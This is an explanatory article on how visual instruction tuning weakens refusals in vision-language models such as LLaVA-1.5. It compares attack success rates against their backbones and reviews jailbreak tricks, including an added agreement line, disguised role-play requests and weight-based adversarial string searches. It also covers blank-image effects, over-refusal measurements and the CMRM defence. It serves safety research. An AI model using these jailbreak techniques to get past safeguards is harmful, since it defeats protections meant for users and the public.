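# How visual instruction tuning weakens a language model's safety training

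## What is visual instruction tuning, and what safety training does it act on?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image-processing component to an existing chat model, then training the combination on instructions about images, such as questions about a picture, paired with good answers. This supervised training is called visual instruction tuning, and it usually updates the language model's own weights. The chat model before any training on images is called the language backbone.

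Most backbones arrive with some safety training. A backbone asked to write a phishing email, for example, will probably decline, and a reply that declines a harmful request is called a refusal. Visual instruction tuning appears to remove part of this behaviour, even for prompts that contain no image. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that VLMs complied with harmful text requests more often than the chat models they were built on. In one such comparison, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, found that the rate of harmful replies rose from about a tenth to more than half. This could happen because visual instruction tuning changes the same weights as the safety training.

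### How a chat model learns to refuse

After pretraining, a language model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse in two ways, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the chat model Llama 2-Chat, describes both.

The team began with supervised examples. Annotators wrote prompts they thought would draw an unsafe reply, then wrote the safe reply the model should give. Training raised the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in that reply. Only the reply's tokens counted towards the loss, the number training tries to reduce. After a few thousand of these examples, the model was already writing more detailed safe replies than the average annotator, and the team moved on.

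What they moved on to was preference training. An annotator writes a risky prompt, looks at two replies from the model and picks the safer one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the chosen reply a higher score than the rejected one, by minimising

loss = −log σ( r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the reward model puts a refusal two points above a harmful answer that the annotator rejected, the loss is about 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by two points, the loss is about 2.13. Meta then trained the chat model towards high-scoring replies, partly by sampling several replies and training on the best, and partly by reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. An early version of the model wrote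 the email, and the version after safety training refused and explained why. A later method, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the reinforcement learning and trains on the preference pairs directly with a simple cross-entropy loss.

Not every backbone has been through both steps. Vicuna v1.5, the backbone of the most studied VLM in this literature, has had only supervised training. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, it is Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Vicuna presumably learned any refusals it gives by imitating ChatGPT's. LMSYS warned in *Vicuna* (2023) that it had not optimised the first version enough to guarantee safety. Vicuna's safety training is therefore rather limited and indirect, and much less deliberate than Llama 2-Chat's. That difference alone can lead experiments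 on the two models to measure quite different amounts of damage.

In both cases the refusals live in the language model's ordinary weights. There is no separate refusal module that later training could leave alone.

### The parts of a VLM

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LLaVA model and gave the method its name. Within months, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an improved version, LLaVA-1.5. The model has three parts.

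The vision encoder is a network called CLIP, which somebody else has already trained on images and captions. It cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide and produces a list of numbers, a vector, for each of the 576 patches. These vectors mean nothing to the language model. The projector, a small network, turns them into vectors that the language model can read. In the original LLaVA it was a single matrix W:

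H = W · Z

where Z holds the encoder's output and H holds vectors of the same length as the language model's own word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. The third part is the language backbone, Vicuna v1.5, which receives the converted patches as if they were a run of extra words next to the user's text and then writes its answer one token at a time.

When the prompt contains no image, the encoder and the projector are not used, and the language model runs alone with the weights it has after visual instruction tuning.

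### Two stages of training

Stage one trains only the projector and keeps the weights of the encoder and the language model frozen. The data are 558,000 captioned images, each turned into a single exchange in which the user asks for a brief description and the caption is the answer. Because the language model's weights don't change, it answers text-only prompts exactly as the backbone does, so any loss of refusals on those prompts must come from stage two.

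Stage two trains the projector and the language model together, while the encoder stays frozen. Liu and colleagues made one pass through 665,000 samples of instructions and answers, 128 at a time, for a total of about 5,200 updates to the weights. This took around 20 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 2 × 10⁻⁵. Meta used the same initial learning rate in the supervised training of Llama 2-Chat, so by that measure stage two is an ordinary, full-strength round of fine-tuning.

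Changing all of the language model's weights in this way is called full fine-tuning. A single attention matrix in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, nearly 17 million numbers, and full fine-tuning may alter every one of them. LoRA, a common alternative, trains far fewer numbers by keeping the original weights fixed and adding small trainable low-rank matrices to them. For the same attention matrix, a LoRA of rank 8 trains one matrix of 4,096 × 8 numbers and another of 8 × 4,096, about 65,000 in total, and adds their product to the original. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) uses LoRA adapters on a language model that it calls frozen. The original weights do stay fixed, but the adapters change the model's output, so its refusals can change too. This differs from a VLM whose language model gets no training at all.

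Researchers still use this 2023 recipe. *ViCA* (2026) follows the same two stages on the same data. Other projects have kept the idea but use much more data. The instruction set of *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), for example, has 22 million samples, more than thirty times as many as the original.

### What the loss leaves out

Stage two uses the standard objective for language models, next-token prediction. For an answer made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

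L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where θ stands for the trainable weights, here those of the projector and the language model. The sum runs over answer tokens only. Suppose the image shows a man in a yellow shirt, the question is what colour the shirt is, and the answer is the single token "Yellow". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. Every update in stage two is an average of small corrections like this one.

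The probability that the model answers a harmful prompt with a particular refusal enters the sum only if that pair is in the training data. Without such pairs, two versions of the model that predict the training answers equally well have the same loss, even if one refuses every harmful prompt and the other refuses none. The formula has no penalty for drifting from the backbone, but a designer who wanted to keep the refusals could add one, or add such pairs to the data.

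The visual instruction tuning loss neither rewards nor penalizes refusals. They may survive if the updates leave the relevant weights mostly unchanged, but how much survives has to be measured. Apart from the added image, this is the same loss used to train the supervised refusals, applied to different data.

### What the instruction data contain

Liu and colleagues list the parts of LLaVA-1.5's stage-two data as follows. The rounded parts add up to 664,000, but they give the total as 665,000.

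| Part | Samples | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA instructions | 158K | Conversation, description and reasoning about an image |
| ShareGPT | 40K | Text-only conversation, no image |
| VQAv2, GQA, OKVQA, OCRVQA | 244K | A word or short phrase about an image |
| A-OKVQA | 66K | The letter of a multiple-choice option |
| TextCaps | 22K | A one-sentence caption |
| RefCOCO, Visual Genome | 134K | A description of a region, or its coordinates |

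The samples in the first row come from the original LLaVA project. GPT-4 wrote them without seeing any pictures. It received captions and object positions as text (for example, people, suitcases and a black SUV in an underground car park) and wrote questions and answers as though it were looking at the scene. For the conversations, Liu and colleagues kept to questions that have a definite answer. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but it also means that the model sees very few cases where it should decline to answer.

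Nearly half of the 665,000 samples require only a word, a phrase or a letter as an answer. Gaps in this kind of data can affect a model's behaviour. The original LLaVA tended to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, which Liu and colleagues attributed to a lack of such questions in its training data. A shortage of refusals might plausibly have a similar effect, though this is only an analogy.

The ShareGPT conversations are the only part of the mixture without images, and make up about 6% of it. Liu and colleagues credit them with better language ability, including answers in languages other than English, but do not cite safety as a reason for using them. Vicuna v1.5 was itself trained on ShareGPT, so this part of the mixture resembles the backbone's earlier training and probably includes some of ChatGPT's refusals. Visual instruction tuning may therefore train the model on a few refusal pairs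 by accident.

### How to measure a lost refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get a non-refusing or harmful reply. A lower ASR is safer. Papers differ in how they judge replies. Zong and colleagues search each reply for stock refusal phrases and count an attack as successful if they find none. Lee and colleagues instead use LLaMA-Guard 3, a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. These methods can disagree, because phrase matching counts a reply that apologises and then gives the instructions as a refusal, and a rambling, useless reply as a successful attack. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a reply as fulfilling the request if it gives substantial help, whatever disclaimers surround that help. ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

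Four sets of text prompts recur. AdvBench has 500 harmful instructions, all phrased as commands. SORRY-Bench has 440, ten for each of 44 topics, plus 20 rewordings of each prompt (slang, misspellings, other languages and so on). WildJailbreak tests models on disguised harmful requests, such as those placed inside a role-play. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) mainly tests for over-refusal, using 250 safe prompts, but it also has 200 unsafe ones.

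Over-refusal means declining a harmless request that looks harmful. Röttger and colleagues asked Llama 2-Chat where to buy a can of coke, and it replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal substances. Over-refusal has to be measured alongside ASR, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. In Meta's own tests, false refusals became more common as the team added safety data. The rate stayed at about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but was much higher on prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

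We can't determine what visual tuning did from a VLM's scores alone, because the VLM may answer harmful prompts that its language backbone already answered. A paired comparison isolates the effect of tuning by giving the same prompts to a VLM and to its own backbone. For example, we can send the scam-email request to Vicuna v1.5 and LLaVA-1.5, both without an image. If Vicuna answers 5 of 100 such prompts and LLaVA-1.5 answers 20, the text-only loss is 15 percentage points. If LLaVA-1.5 answers 30 when we attach a picture to the same prompts, the further 10 points are an image effect. This is a separate failure, because LLaVA-1.5's weights did not change between its two tests.

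The surrounding text also has to match, because even without any training, a few lines of it can greatly change how often a model refuses. Röttger and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat fully refused 38% of their safe prompts with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message) and 14% without it. Zong and colleagues accordingly gave both models identical texts and set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from the replies. This lets them test fairly cleanly whether the same language model, given the same text and no image, refuses less after visual instruction tuning than before.

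## How much refusal is lost on text-only prompts?

VLMs answer plainly worded harmful requests between 0 and about 20 percentage points more often than their language backbones do, depending on the models and prompts. The increase is usually larger when the request includes a jailbreak, and it exceeds 40 points in some comparisons. These figures come from four papers published in 2023 and 2024, and most are for backbones from the Llama 2 family. They don't cover VLMs from 2025 and 2026.

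### Plainly worded requests

Zong and colleagues compared three pairs of models. Two pairs consist of Vicuna v1.5 and LLaVA-1.5, one with 7 billion weights and the other with 13 billion. The third consists of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat and MiniGPT-v2, a VLM from a different research group with its own training data. They scored the replies by looking for refusal phrases, then again with Llama-Guard, an earlier version of the classifier that Lee and colleagues used. They also ran AdvBench a second time with an instruction after each request to begin the answer with words of agreement. The table gives the ASR in percent, with the backbone before the arrow and the VLM after it.

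| Pair | Prompts | Refusal phrases | Llama-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LLaVA-1.5 7B | AdvBench | 3.28 → 6.45 | 2.50 → 6.92 |
| | AdvBench with extra line | 69.42 → 78.27 | 80.96 → 81.15 |
| | XSTest, unsafe prompts | 9.50 → 26.50 | 1.50 → 11.00 |
| Vicuna 13B, LLaVA-1.5 13B | AdvBench | 0.38 → 2.12 | 0.19 → 0.38 |
| | AdvBench with extra line | 49.81 → 74.23 | 65.38 → 82.14 |
| | XSTest, unsafe prompts | 5.50 → 10.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
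| Llama 2-Chat 7B, MiniGPT-v2 | AdvBench | 0.00 → 19.04 | 2.12 → 12.50 |
| | AdvBench with extra line | 7.50 → 22.50 | 3.65 → 15.00 |
| | XSTest, unsafe prompts | 3.00 → 16.50 | 2.00 → 6.50 |

Plain AdvBench requests are blunt commands to do something obviously criminal or cruel, and both models in the smaller Vicuna pair refuse nearly all of them. Out of 500 requests, Vicuna answered about 16 and LLaVA-1.5 about 32, so the ASR roughly doubled but remained low.

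XSTest's unsafe prompts are mostly questions, such as how to shoot a person. Of Vicuna's 200 replies to them, 19 contained no refusal phrase, compared with 53 of LLaVA-1.5's. This rise of 17 percentage points is more than five times the rise on AdvBench for the same two models, scored the same way. The measured loss of refusal therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts, even among plain requests.

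Llama 2-Chat, which had much more deliberate safety training than Vicuna, refused all 500 AdvBench requests. MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, answered about 95 of them. Of the three pairs, the one whose backbone had the most careful safety training therefore lost the most refusals on plain requests. The loss may be larger because such a backbone has more refusal behavior to lose, or because MiniGPT-v2 differs from LLaVA-1.5 in its data and in how it updates the language model. This comparison can't separate the two explanations.

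Lee and colleagues come closer to doing so, because they trained Llama 2-Chat 7B with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe itself, after removing unsafe examples from the data. On SORRY-Bench, whose basic requests are also in plain words, the ASR rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. In one of their examples, Llama 2-Chat declined a request for malicious code that the VLM fulfilled. The rise of about 20 points is close to the rise for MiniGPT-v2 on AdvBench, so two different recipes seem to have raised the same backbone's ASR by a similar amount. The prompts and scorers differ, though, so the match may be partly luck.

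A smaller test gives lower figures for most models. Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Are in This Image?*, fed 100 harmful requests directly into the language model part of four LLaVA models and into their four backbones. GPT-3.5 judged whether the replies were harmful. The ASR rose from 2% in Vicuna v1.5 7B to 6% in its LLaVA version, and stayed at 1% for the 13B pair. It was 0% for both Llama 2-Chat 13B and its VLM. Only the pair with Vicuna v0 7B, an older version of the same backbone, rose sharply, from 2% to 20%.

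With 100 prompts, a rise from 2 to 6 could be due to which prompts were sampled, since the standard error of the difference is nearly 3 points, but a rise from 2 to 20 is almost certainly too large for that explanation. The 4-point rise for the Vicuna v1.5 7B pair agrees well with the 3 or 4 points that Zong and colleagues found on AdvBench. However, Tu and colleagues followed the AdvBench paper's experimental set-up and probably drew their requests from the same list, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the requests were independent.

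Neither paper found much loss of refusals on plain requests in the larger Vicuna pair. Llama-Guard flagged one more unsafe reply from LLaVA-1.5 13B than from Vicuna 13B across all of AdvBench, and no more on XSTest. Someone who tested only this pair on these prompts could reasonably conclude that visual instruction tuning doesn't weaken refusals.

### Requests with a trick added

LLaVA-1.5 13B kept nearly all of its refusals to blunt requests, but a single extra sentence overcame them much more often than it overcame Vicuna's. When Zong and colleagues added their line about opening with words of agreement, the ASR was 49.8% for Vicuna 13B and 74.2% for LLaVA-1.5 13B. The gap is 24 points by this measure and 17 points when Llama-Guard is the judge.

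The 7B pair behaves differently. With the extra line, ASR was 69% for Vicuna 7B and 78% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, or about 81% for both by Llama-Guard's count. Vicuna 7B already complied with most of the requests, so there were few refusals left to lose, and the small gap doesn't show that LLaVA-1.5 7B kept its safety training. The text-only loss can't exceed 100% minus the backbone's own ASR. It will also be small if the prompts are so blatant that even a weakened model refuses them. We can therefore learn little from a small loss at either extreme, and a paired comparison is most informative on prompts that the backbone refuses by a fairly narrow margin.

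MiniGPT-v2 doesn't fit this pattern well. It answered 19% of the plain AdvBench requests and only 22.5% with the extra line, while Llama 2-Chat went from 0% to 7.5%. The extra line therefore narrowed the gap between the two models from 19 to 15 percentage points. Perhaps MiniGPT-v2's failures depend more on what the request is about than on how it ends, but the totals alone aren't enough to confirm this.

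Tu and colleagues used a much stronger attack, an automatic search that uses a model's weights to find text that makes the model likely to answer a harmful request when added to it. They ran the search separately on each backbone and each VLM. It succeeded on 94% to 98% of requests for the three Vicuna backbones and 97% or 98% for their VLMs, so the backbones' rates had little room to rise. For Llama 2-Chat 13B, it succeeded on 23% of requests, compared with 86% for its VLM.

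Both models in this pair had an ASR of zero on plain requests, but the optimised test showed a loss of 63 points. Tu and colleagues then tried each model's strings on the other. Strings found on the backbone, Llama 2-Chat, worked on the VLM for 21% of requests, almost the same rate as on Llama 2-Chat itself. None of the strings found on the VLM worked on Llama 2-Chat.

An attacker needs the model's weights to run a search like this, which is a strong assumption, though anyone can download the weights of these models. The disguised requests in WildJailbreak are closer to what an ordinary user could write. Lee and colleagues found that Llama 2-Chat 7B gave harmful replies to 10.9% of these prompts and its VLM to 58.1%, a gap of 47 points. On SORRY-Bench, the gap between the same two models, judged by the same classifier, was 20 points. I would put more weight on this comparison between benchmarks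 than on any comparison between papers, since only the prompts change.

The VLM's ASR on text prompts, measured every 400 updates, climbed throughout training, so the model lost its refusals gradually. This run used batches of 64 samples instead of 128, so it took about twice as many updates as the original run, which may have added to the damage.

### Three points or forty-seven?

The two main papers disagree most sharply about a pair of models they both tested, Vicuna v1.5 7B and LLaVA-1.5 7B. Zong and colleagues found that the share of harmful text-only requests answered rose 3 points on AdvBench, from 3.28% for Vicuna to 6.45% for LLaVA. Lee and colleagues found that it rose 47 points, from 11.6% to 58.7%, averaged over SORRY-Bench and WildJailbreak.

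The models themselves are probably not the reason. Lee and colleagues say they trained their own VLM from Vicuna, but they report the same four scores for it as for the released LLaVA-1.5, to the decimal place. The two are either the same model or behave almost identically.

The scoring method might be the cause, since a phrase search and a classifier can disagree. In an example from Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 13B was asked for a fake product review and wrote a glowing one about a smartphone. Llama-Guard classed the review as safe, presumably because nothing in the text looks dangerous. The phrase search counted it as a successful attack, which is surely right.

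But the second round of scoring shows that this matters very little on AdvBench, where changing from refusal phrases to Llama-Guard raises the loss for this pair from 3.2 points to 4.4. On XSTest, the same change lowers the loss from 17 points to 9.5. None of these losses is close to 47 points. Lee and colleagues used a later version of the classifier and allowed replies of up to 512 tokens, compared with 256 for Zong and colleagues, so their classifier had more text in which to find something harmful. It would be surprising if these differences accounted for 40 points.

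The loss of refusals doesn't seem to come from the VLM writing worse and having its muddled replies counted as successful attacks. On AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT compares a model's replies with those of an older model, Vicuna 7B won 62.5% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 7B won 61.5%. The tuning did weaken some abilities unrelated to safety, as LLaVA-1.5 dropped 12 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Lee and colleagues found no overall decline in Llama 2-Chat, which averaged 51.4% on seven language benchmarks both before and after tuning.

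The averaging explains a little more. For the Llama 2-Chat pair, Lee and colleagues give both the separate scores and the average, so we can work out how much each benchmark counts. If w is the weight on WildJailbreak, the VLM's scores give

58.1w + 26.2(1 − w) = 54.4

and w is about 0.88. The backbone's scores give the same answer. The average is therefore mostly a WildJailbreak score. With equal weights, the rise for Llama 2-Chat would be 33 points instead of 44.

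Only averages are reported for the Vicuna pair, but they still limit how small the loss on WildJailbreak could have been. If the two benchmarks are weighted equally, LLaVA-1.5 must have failed on at least 53% of WildJailbreak, even if it answered every SORRY-Bench request. Vicuna can't have failed on more than about 13%, even if it refused every SORRY-Bench request. The loss on WildJailbreak was therefore at least 40 points, regardless of how the models did on SORRY-Bench's plain requests.

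This leaves the difficulty of the prompts as the main explanation, and it's a good one. In one paper that used a single scorer, the loss for Llama 2-Chat more than doubled when requests were disguised. The same LLaVA-1.5 model could therefore lose 3 points on blunt commands and 40 or more on disguised requests.

Vicuna 7B's low failure rate on disguised requests looks odd. Lee and colleagues have it failing on at most 13% of prompts designed to get past refusals, yet Zong and colleagues got it to answer 69% of AdvBench requests by adding one line. That line may work unusually well against Vicuna, or the two teams may have set up the model differently, for example with different system prompts. If the backbone's 11.6% is too low for a reason like this, the 47-point estimate is too high. Neither paper runs both models on both sets of prompts with both scorers, which would settle the matter.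 Until then, the 3 points are best treated as a fair estimate for blunt requests, and the 47 points as a rougher estimate for disguised ones.

### How much of the change is less over-refusal?

A model that refuses fewer harmful requests may also refuse fewer harmless ones, and the second change is an improvement. XSTest includes both kinds of prompt. For instance, it has a question about shooting a person and another about shooting a photo.

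The 7B LLaVA-1.5 answered 34 more of the 200 unsafe prompts than the 7B Vicuna did, and 43 more of the 250 safe ones. Zong and colleagues see this as a greater tendency to accept instructions, harmful or not.

We can test that reading with a measure from signal detection theory, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates how well a model tells two kinds of prompt apart from how readily it refuses:

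d′ = z(share of unsafe prompts refused) − z(share of safe prompts refused)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that refuses safe and unsafe prompts equally often has a d′ of zero, whatever its refusal rate. Vicuna 7B refused 90.5% of the unsafe prompts and 26% of the safe ones, which gives a d′ of 1.31 + 0.64 = 1.95. LLaVA-1.5 7B refused 73.5% and 8.8%, which gives 0.63 + 1.35 = 1.98. The table shows the same calculation for all three pairs, using the refusal-phrase scores.

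| Pair | Unsafe prompts refused (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 90.5 → 73.5 | 26.0 → 8.8 | 1.95 → 1.98 |
| Vicuna 13B, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 94.5 → 90.0 | 24.8 → 14.8 | 2.28 → 2.33 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, MiniGPT-v2 | 97.0 → 83.5 | 31.6 → 11.2 | 2.36 → 2.19 |

The value of d′ hardly changes, and even the drop for MiniGPT-v2 could be due to chance with this many prompts. On XSTest, then, the VLMs seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as their backbones did, but to answer both more often.

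This means that a higher ASR is weak evidence that the VLM can no longer recognize harmful requests, and that some of the backbone's low ASR came from a general caution that its users probably found annoying. The loss still isn't acceptable. Llama-Guard judged 22 of LLaVA-1.5's replies to the unsafe prompts to be unsafe, compared with 3 of Vicuna 7B's, so a person who wants help with something harmful is better off with the VLM, whatever caused the loss.

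Lee and colleagues found a similar loss of refusals in Llama 2-Chat. Its refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 68% to 19.6%, while its ASR on harmful text prompts rose by 44 points. The initial 68% is strangely high, since Zong and colleagues found that the same backbone refused only 31.6% of those prompts. Different system prompts could explain the gap, because Röttger and colleagues found that the larger Llama 2-Chat refused far fewer XSTest safe prompts without its original system prompt.

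Their results for Vicuna are much harder to explain this way. Vicuna refused 27.3% of the safe prompts and LLaVA-1.5, the VLM built on it, refused 25.3%, yet the ASR on harmful prompts rose by 47 points. If this is right, LLaVA-1.5 kept refusing safe prompts while refusing far fewer harmful ones, so a general increase in willingness to answer can't be the explanation. Zong and colleagues, however, found a similar rate of refusal on safe prompts for Vicuna (26%) but a much lower one for LLaVA-1.5 (8.8%).

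A difference in scoring could produce this only if it affected just one of the two models. But the scoring method is unclear, because Lee and colleagues describe it as a keyword search in one place and as a judgement by GPT-4 in another. Their figures for a fully tuned Llama 2-Chat also vary, with 19.6% of safe prompts refused in the main results and 25.1% in a later comparison of training methods. That 5.5-point gap is too small to cast doubt on the 48-point fall for Llama 2-Chat, but it is a reason to be cautious about a result that depends on a VLM figure being 25% rather than 9%.

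Lower over-refusal probably explains much of the change on short, plain prompts like XSTest's. It is a less convincing explanation for the losses on WildJailbreak or under optimised attacks, where none of these papers measured how the same models respond to harmless requests disguised in similar ways.

### Replies judged by hand

All the scores so far come from phrase searches or other language models. For *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) read the replies themselves. They took 40 questions, five for each of eight prohibited uses such as fraud, privacy violations and political campaigning. They asked each question plainly, then again with each of four jailbreak prompts that had previously worked on ChatGPT, for 200 queries per model. Three backbones answered the queries once, and three VLMs answered them twice with different images, giving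 1,800 replies in total.

The authors labelled each reply as a refusal, harmful, neutral or not applicable. The neutral label covers replies that neither refuse nor do harm, which phrase searches can misclassify. For example, a model asked how to screen job candidates by race may respond with advice on preventing discrimination. The labellers agreed fairly well on a sample of 100 replies, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They set aside 38 replies as not applicable, most of them repetitive or incoherent.

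LLaVA-1.5 13B gave harmful replies 6 points more often than Vicuna 13B on the plain questions and 27.5 points more often with the jailbreak prompts. Six points on 40 questions is only two or three questions, so the first figure is shaky. Both are nonetheless close to what other teams found for this pair by quite different means:

| Source | Judge | Rise on plain requests (points) | Rise with a trick added (points) |
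|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 1.7 | 24.4 |
| Zong and colleagues | Llama-Guard | 0.2 | 16.8 |
| Tu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 (backbone already at 94%) |
| Pantazopoulos and colleagues | The authors | 6 | 27.5 |

Zong and colleagues and Tu and colleagues took their plain requests from AdvBench or similar datasets. Apart from the case where the backbone had almost no refusals left, the table is consistent with a small loss of refusals on plain requests and a loss of about 15 to 30 points when a simple trick is added to the request. This pattern seems fairly secure for LLaVA-1.5 13B.

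Pantazopoulos and colleagues also tested two pairs outside the Llama family: Qwen-Chat with Qwen-VL-Chat, and InternLM2-Chat with InternLM-XComposer2. In both, the VLM gave harmful replies more often than its backbone, though these models were less harmful overall than Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5. The three VLMs connect images to the language model in different ways, and two of them also train the vision encoder. The loss is therefore unlikely to be specific to Vicuna or to LLaVA's design. However, the developers of Qwen and InternLM disclose little about their safety training, so it's hard to know how much of it the backbones had to lose.

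Their comparison always gave the VLMs an image, so it isn't a pure test of text. One set of replies used the picture from LLaVA's training data that best matched the question. The other used a plain white square, meant to stand in for having no image. But a white square still passes through the vision encoder and the projector, and in LLaVA-1.5 it adds 576 vectors to the language model's input. The matching picture led to more harmful replies on plain questions, while the white square led to more with the jailbreak prompts. Pantazopoulos and colleagues didn't test the VLMs without an image, so the image may account for some of their 27.5 points.

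## Is this the same failure as being misled by an image?

No, these are different failures. Visual instruction tuning can make a model stop refusing some text prompts, whereas attaching an image can stop the same model from refusing a request it would otherwise refuse. The second failure requires no change to the weights, and it is much larger in the one study below that measures both. Papers often measure the two together, as Pantazopoulos and colleagues did.

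### Two differences and what they require

Both quantities are differences between attack success rates:

text-only loss = ASR(VLM, text) − ASR(backbone, text)

image effect = ASR(VLM, text + image) − ASR(VLM, text)

Measuring the text-only loss takes two models and one set of prompts. Measuring the image effect takes one model and two versions of each prompt. If we add the two, the VLM's text-only ASR cancels out:

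total = ASR(VLM, text + image) − ASR(backbone, text)

In the earlier made-up example, the rates were 5% for Vicuna, 20% for LLaVA-1.5 and 30% for LLaVA-1.5 with a picture, a total increase of 25 points. A team that skipped the middle measurement would see only the total increase, and could attribute all of it to either visual instruction tuning or the picture.

Researchers also use images in two ways. They may attach a picture to a request whose text is already harmful, which tests the image effect as defined here. Or they may move the harm into the picture, for example by showing a bomb and asking how to make the object in the image. This also changes the wording of the request, and the model may fail only because it did not connect the picture with danger.

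### A blank image is enough

The clearest measurements of the image effect come from Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025; not the Liu who led the LLaVA work), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests paired with harmless photographs, in which the words alone make the bad intent clear. They also paired 330 jailbreak prompts from the JailbreakLLMs collection with ordinary photographs. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged unsafe.

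| Model | Prompts | Text only | Blank image | Original image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | VLSafe | 1.91 | 56.87 | 61.53 |
| | JailbreakLLMs | 12.73 | 23.94 | 21.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | VLSafe | 0.68 | 38.51 | 31.80 |
| | JailbreakLLMs | 3.03 | 16.29 | 12.42 |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | VLSafe | 4.13 | 52.36 | 57.09 |
| | JailbreakLLMs | 10.23 | 23.86 | 19.32 |

On VLSafe, the image effect for LLaVA-1.5 7B is about 60 points, and a blank image produces 55 of them. For the 13B model, the blank image did more damage than the real photograph. When Liu and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written caption, the 7B model's rate was only 5.52%. The harm here therefore comes from having any image in the input, and the image's content matters very little.

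The image effect is much smaller on the jailbreak prompts, at about 9 points for each of the three models. The text-only loss, by contrast, tends to be small on plain requests and large on requests that include a trick. This is some evidence that the failures have different causes, though it comes from only two sets of prompts.

### The shift account and its correction

Each layer of a VLM represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Liu and colleagues plotted the last token's hidden state at the top layer in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Prompts with images and prompts without them formed clearly separate groups. Their explanation is that the backbone learned to refuse from text prompts, and an image moves the hidden state out of the region where that learning applies.

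The plot alone is weak evidence that the shift in the model's internal state reduces refusals. An image makes the input much longer, which would probably shift the state whether or not refusals depended on it. A better test is to undo the shift and see whether the refusals come back.

Their method for doing this, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), edits the hidden states while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. It treats the state h_o, from a request with its picture, as an ideal state h* plus an unwanted shift. To estimate the shift, it runs the same request with a meaningless image, giving h_c, and with no image, giving h_t. The corrected state is

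h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

where α sets the strength. Suppose the state were a single number: 0 for the text alone, 4 with a blank image and 5 with the real photograph. With α at 1, the corrected state is 5 + (0 − 4) = 1. This is close to the text state but keeps the one unit that the photograph's content added.

That is the third equation in the paper. The sixth, which describes the edit, defines the vector as h_t − h_c and then subtracts it. In the example this gives 9, which is further from the text state than before. The mismatch appears in both the 2024 preprint by Liu and colleagues and the published version. They describe the edit as pulling states back towards text, so presumably they added the vector in their experiments and the sixth equation has a sign error.

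One version of CMRM computes a vector for each request, and the other uses PCA to find a single direction for a whole dataset. On VLSafe with the original photographs, the first cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's rate of unsafe replies from 61.53% to 3.15%, and the second cut it to 5.41%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell by about two points in both cases. A direction computed from VLSafe alone also worked on the jailbreak prompts, where the rate fell from 21.52% to 6.06%. This suggests that images shift the model's internal state in much the same way whatever the request.

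Some of the results are better than the theory predicts. ShareGPT4V gave unsafe replies to 10.23% of the jailbreak prompts when they were text only, but to only 1.14% with an image and CMRM. If CMRM only reversed the shift caused by the image, the rate should return to about the text-only figure. CMRM probably also makes the model more likely to refuse in general. Tests on science questions and descriptions of photographs wouldn't reveal much of this, because few of those prompts look dangerous.

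The method also depends heavily on its settings. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran CMRM with the vector defined as image minus text, so that subtracting it gives the right sign. LLaVA-1.5's refusals on another benchmark rose only from 25% to 38%. CMRM and three similar methods also lowered average scores on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by 21% to 32%. But Zhang and colleagues edited every token at one layer with α at 2, whereas the original method edits the last token at all layers. Liu and colleagues had already found that LLaVA-1.5 7B gave 17% unsafe replies when they edited only layers 5 to 24 of 32, compared with 4% when they edited all the layers. The re-run is therefore a poor guide to how well the original works, though it shows that the benefit can easily shrink when the settings change.

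### The missing backbone

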